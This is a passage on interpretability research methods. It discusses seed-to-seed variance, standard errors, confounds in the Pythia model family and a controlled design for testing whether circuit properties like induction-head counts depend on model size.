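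Venkatesh's induction counts of 22 and 28 are a good example. Suppose that retraining a model changes its count with a standard deviation $s$ of 5 heads, at either size. If researchers compare the averages of $n$ runs at each size, then even with no effect of size, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If scores for how hard a circuit is to break have a standard deviation of 5 between runs at the same model size, then with one run each of a small and a large model, the standard error of the difference is about 7, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable. With ten runs each, the standard error is about 2.2, and the same gap would be good evidence that the larger model's circuit is harder to break. The figure of 5 is made up, because nobody has published the real one for this measure or for most of the others that researchers have used to compare circuits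 across sizes.

### An experiment that would isolate size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train models with:

- one architecture, including the type of attention and the activation function, and a fixed rule for how depth and width grow;
- the same tokenizer, data and number of training tokens;
- several seeds at each size.

Before looking at the results, researchers would also have to choose the prompts, the measure, any cutoffs and a task that the smallest model can already do. Otherwise they would have too much freedom to find an effect, because a different cutoff can double the share of universal neurons and a different measure of in-context learning can reverse which heads matter most.

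Researchers can't change a model's size and hold everything else constant. Larger models usually need a lower learning rate, for example. Models trained on the same number of tokens also aren't necessarily equally well trained. Pythia's 300 billion tokens amount to 25 per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model and about 21,000 per parameter for the 14-million-parameter one. Van der Wal and colleagues found that performance declined partway through training at every size below 410 million parameters, most of all in the smallest models. A comparison of final checkpoints can therefore include small models whose performance has already declined. One solution is to compare the models twice, once after the same number of tokens and once at the same loss. If a difference appears only in the first comparison, it probably depends more on how well the models predict text than on their size.

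Pythia comes closest to this design among the public model families that researchers have used for these questions. It now has ten sizes with the same data, batch size and type of attention, and its many checkpoints make both comparisons possible. But its depth doesn't grow steadily with size, and the extra seeds stop at 410 million parameters. At larger sizes, the only second run was trained on data with near-duplicates removed, so the data differ too. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with different seeds, but the team that trained them had not released them.

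Trott's study is the closest so far to a controlled test. It applied a single measure to nine seeds at each of four model sizes. However, its largest model is only about 30 times the size of the smallest, and the study measured where heads attend, not how much the model depends on them.

Researchers could improve on this without training new models by running an ablation test on all fifty small models, measuring how much the results vary between seeds, and checking whether the larger Pythia models fall outside that range. This assumes that seeds don't matter more in larger models, but the two failed runs at 410 million parameters cast some doubt on that. Testing the effect of attention type would require new models, but they could be small. Ten models of 160 million parameters, half of them with shared keys and values, would test Venkatesh's claim much better than comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5.
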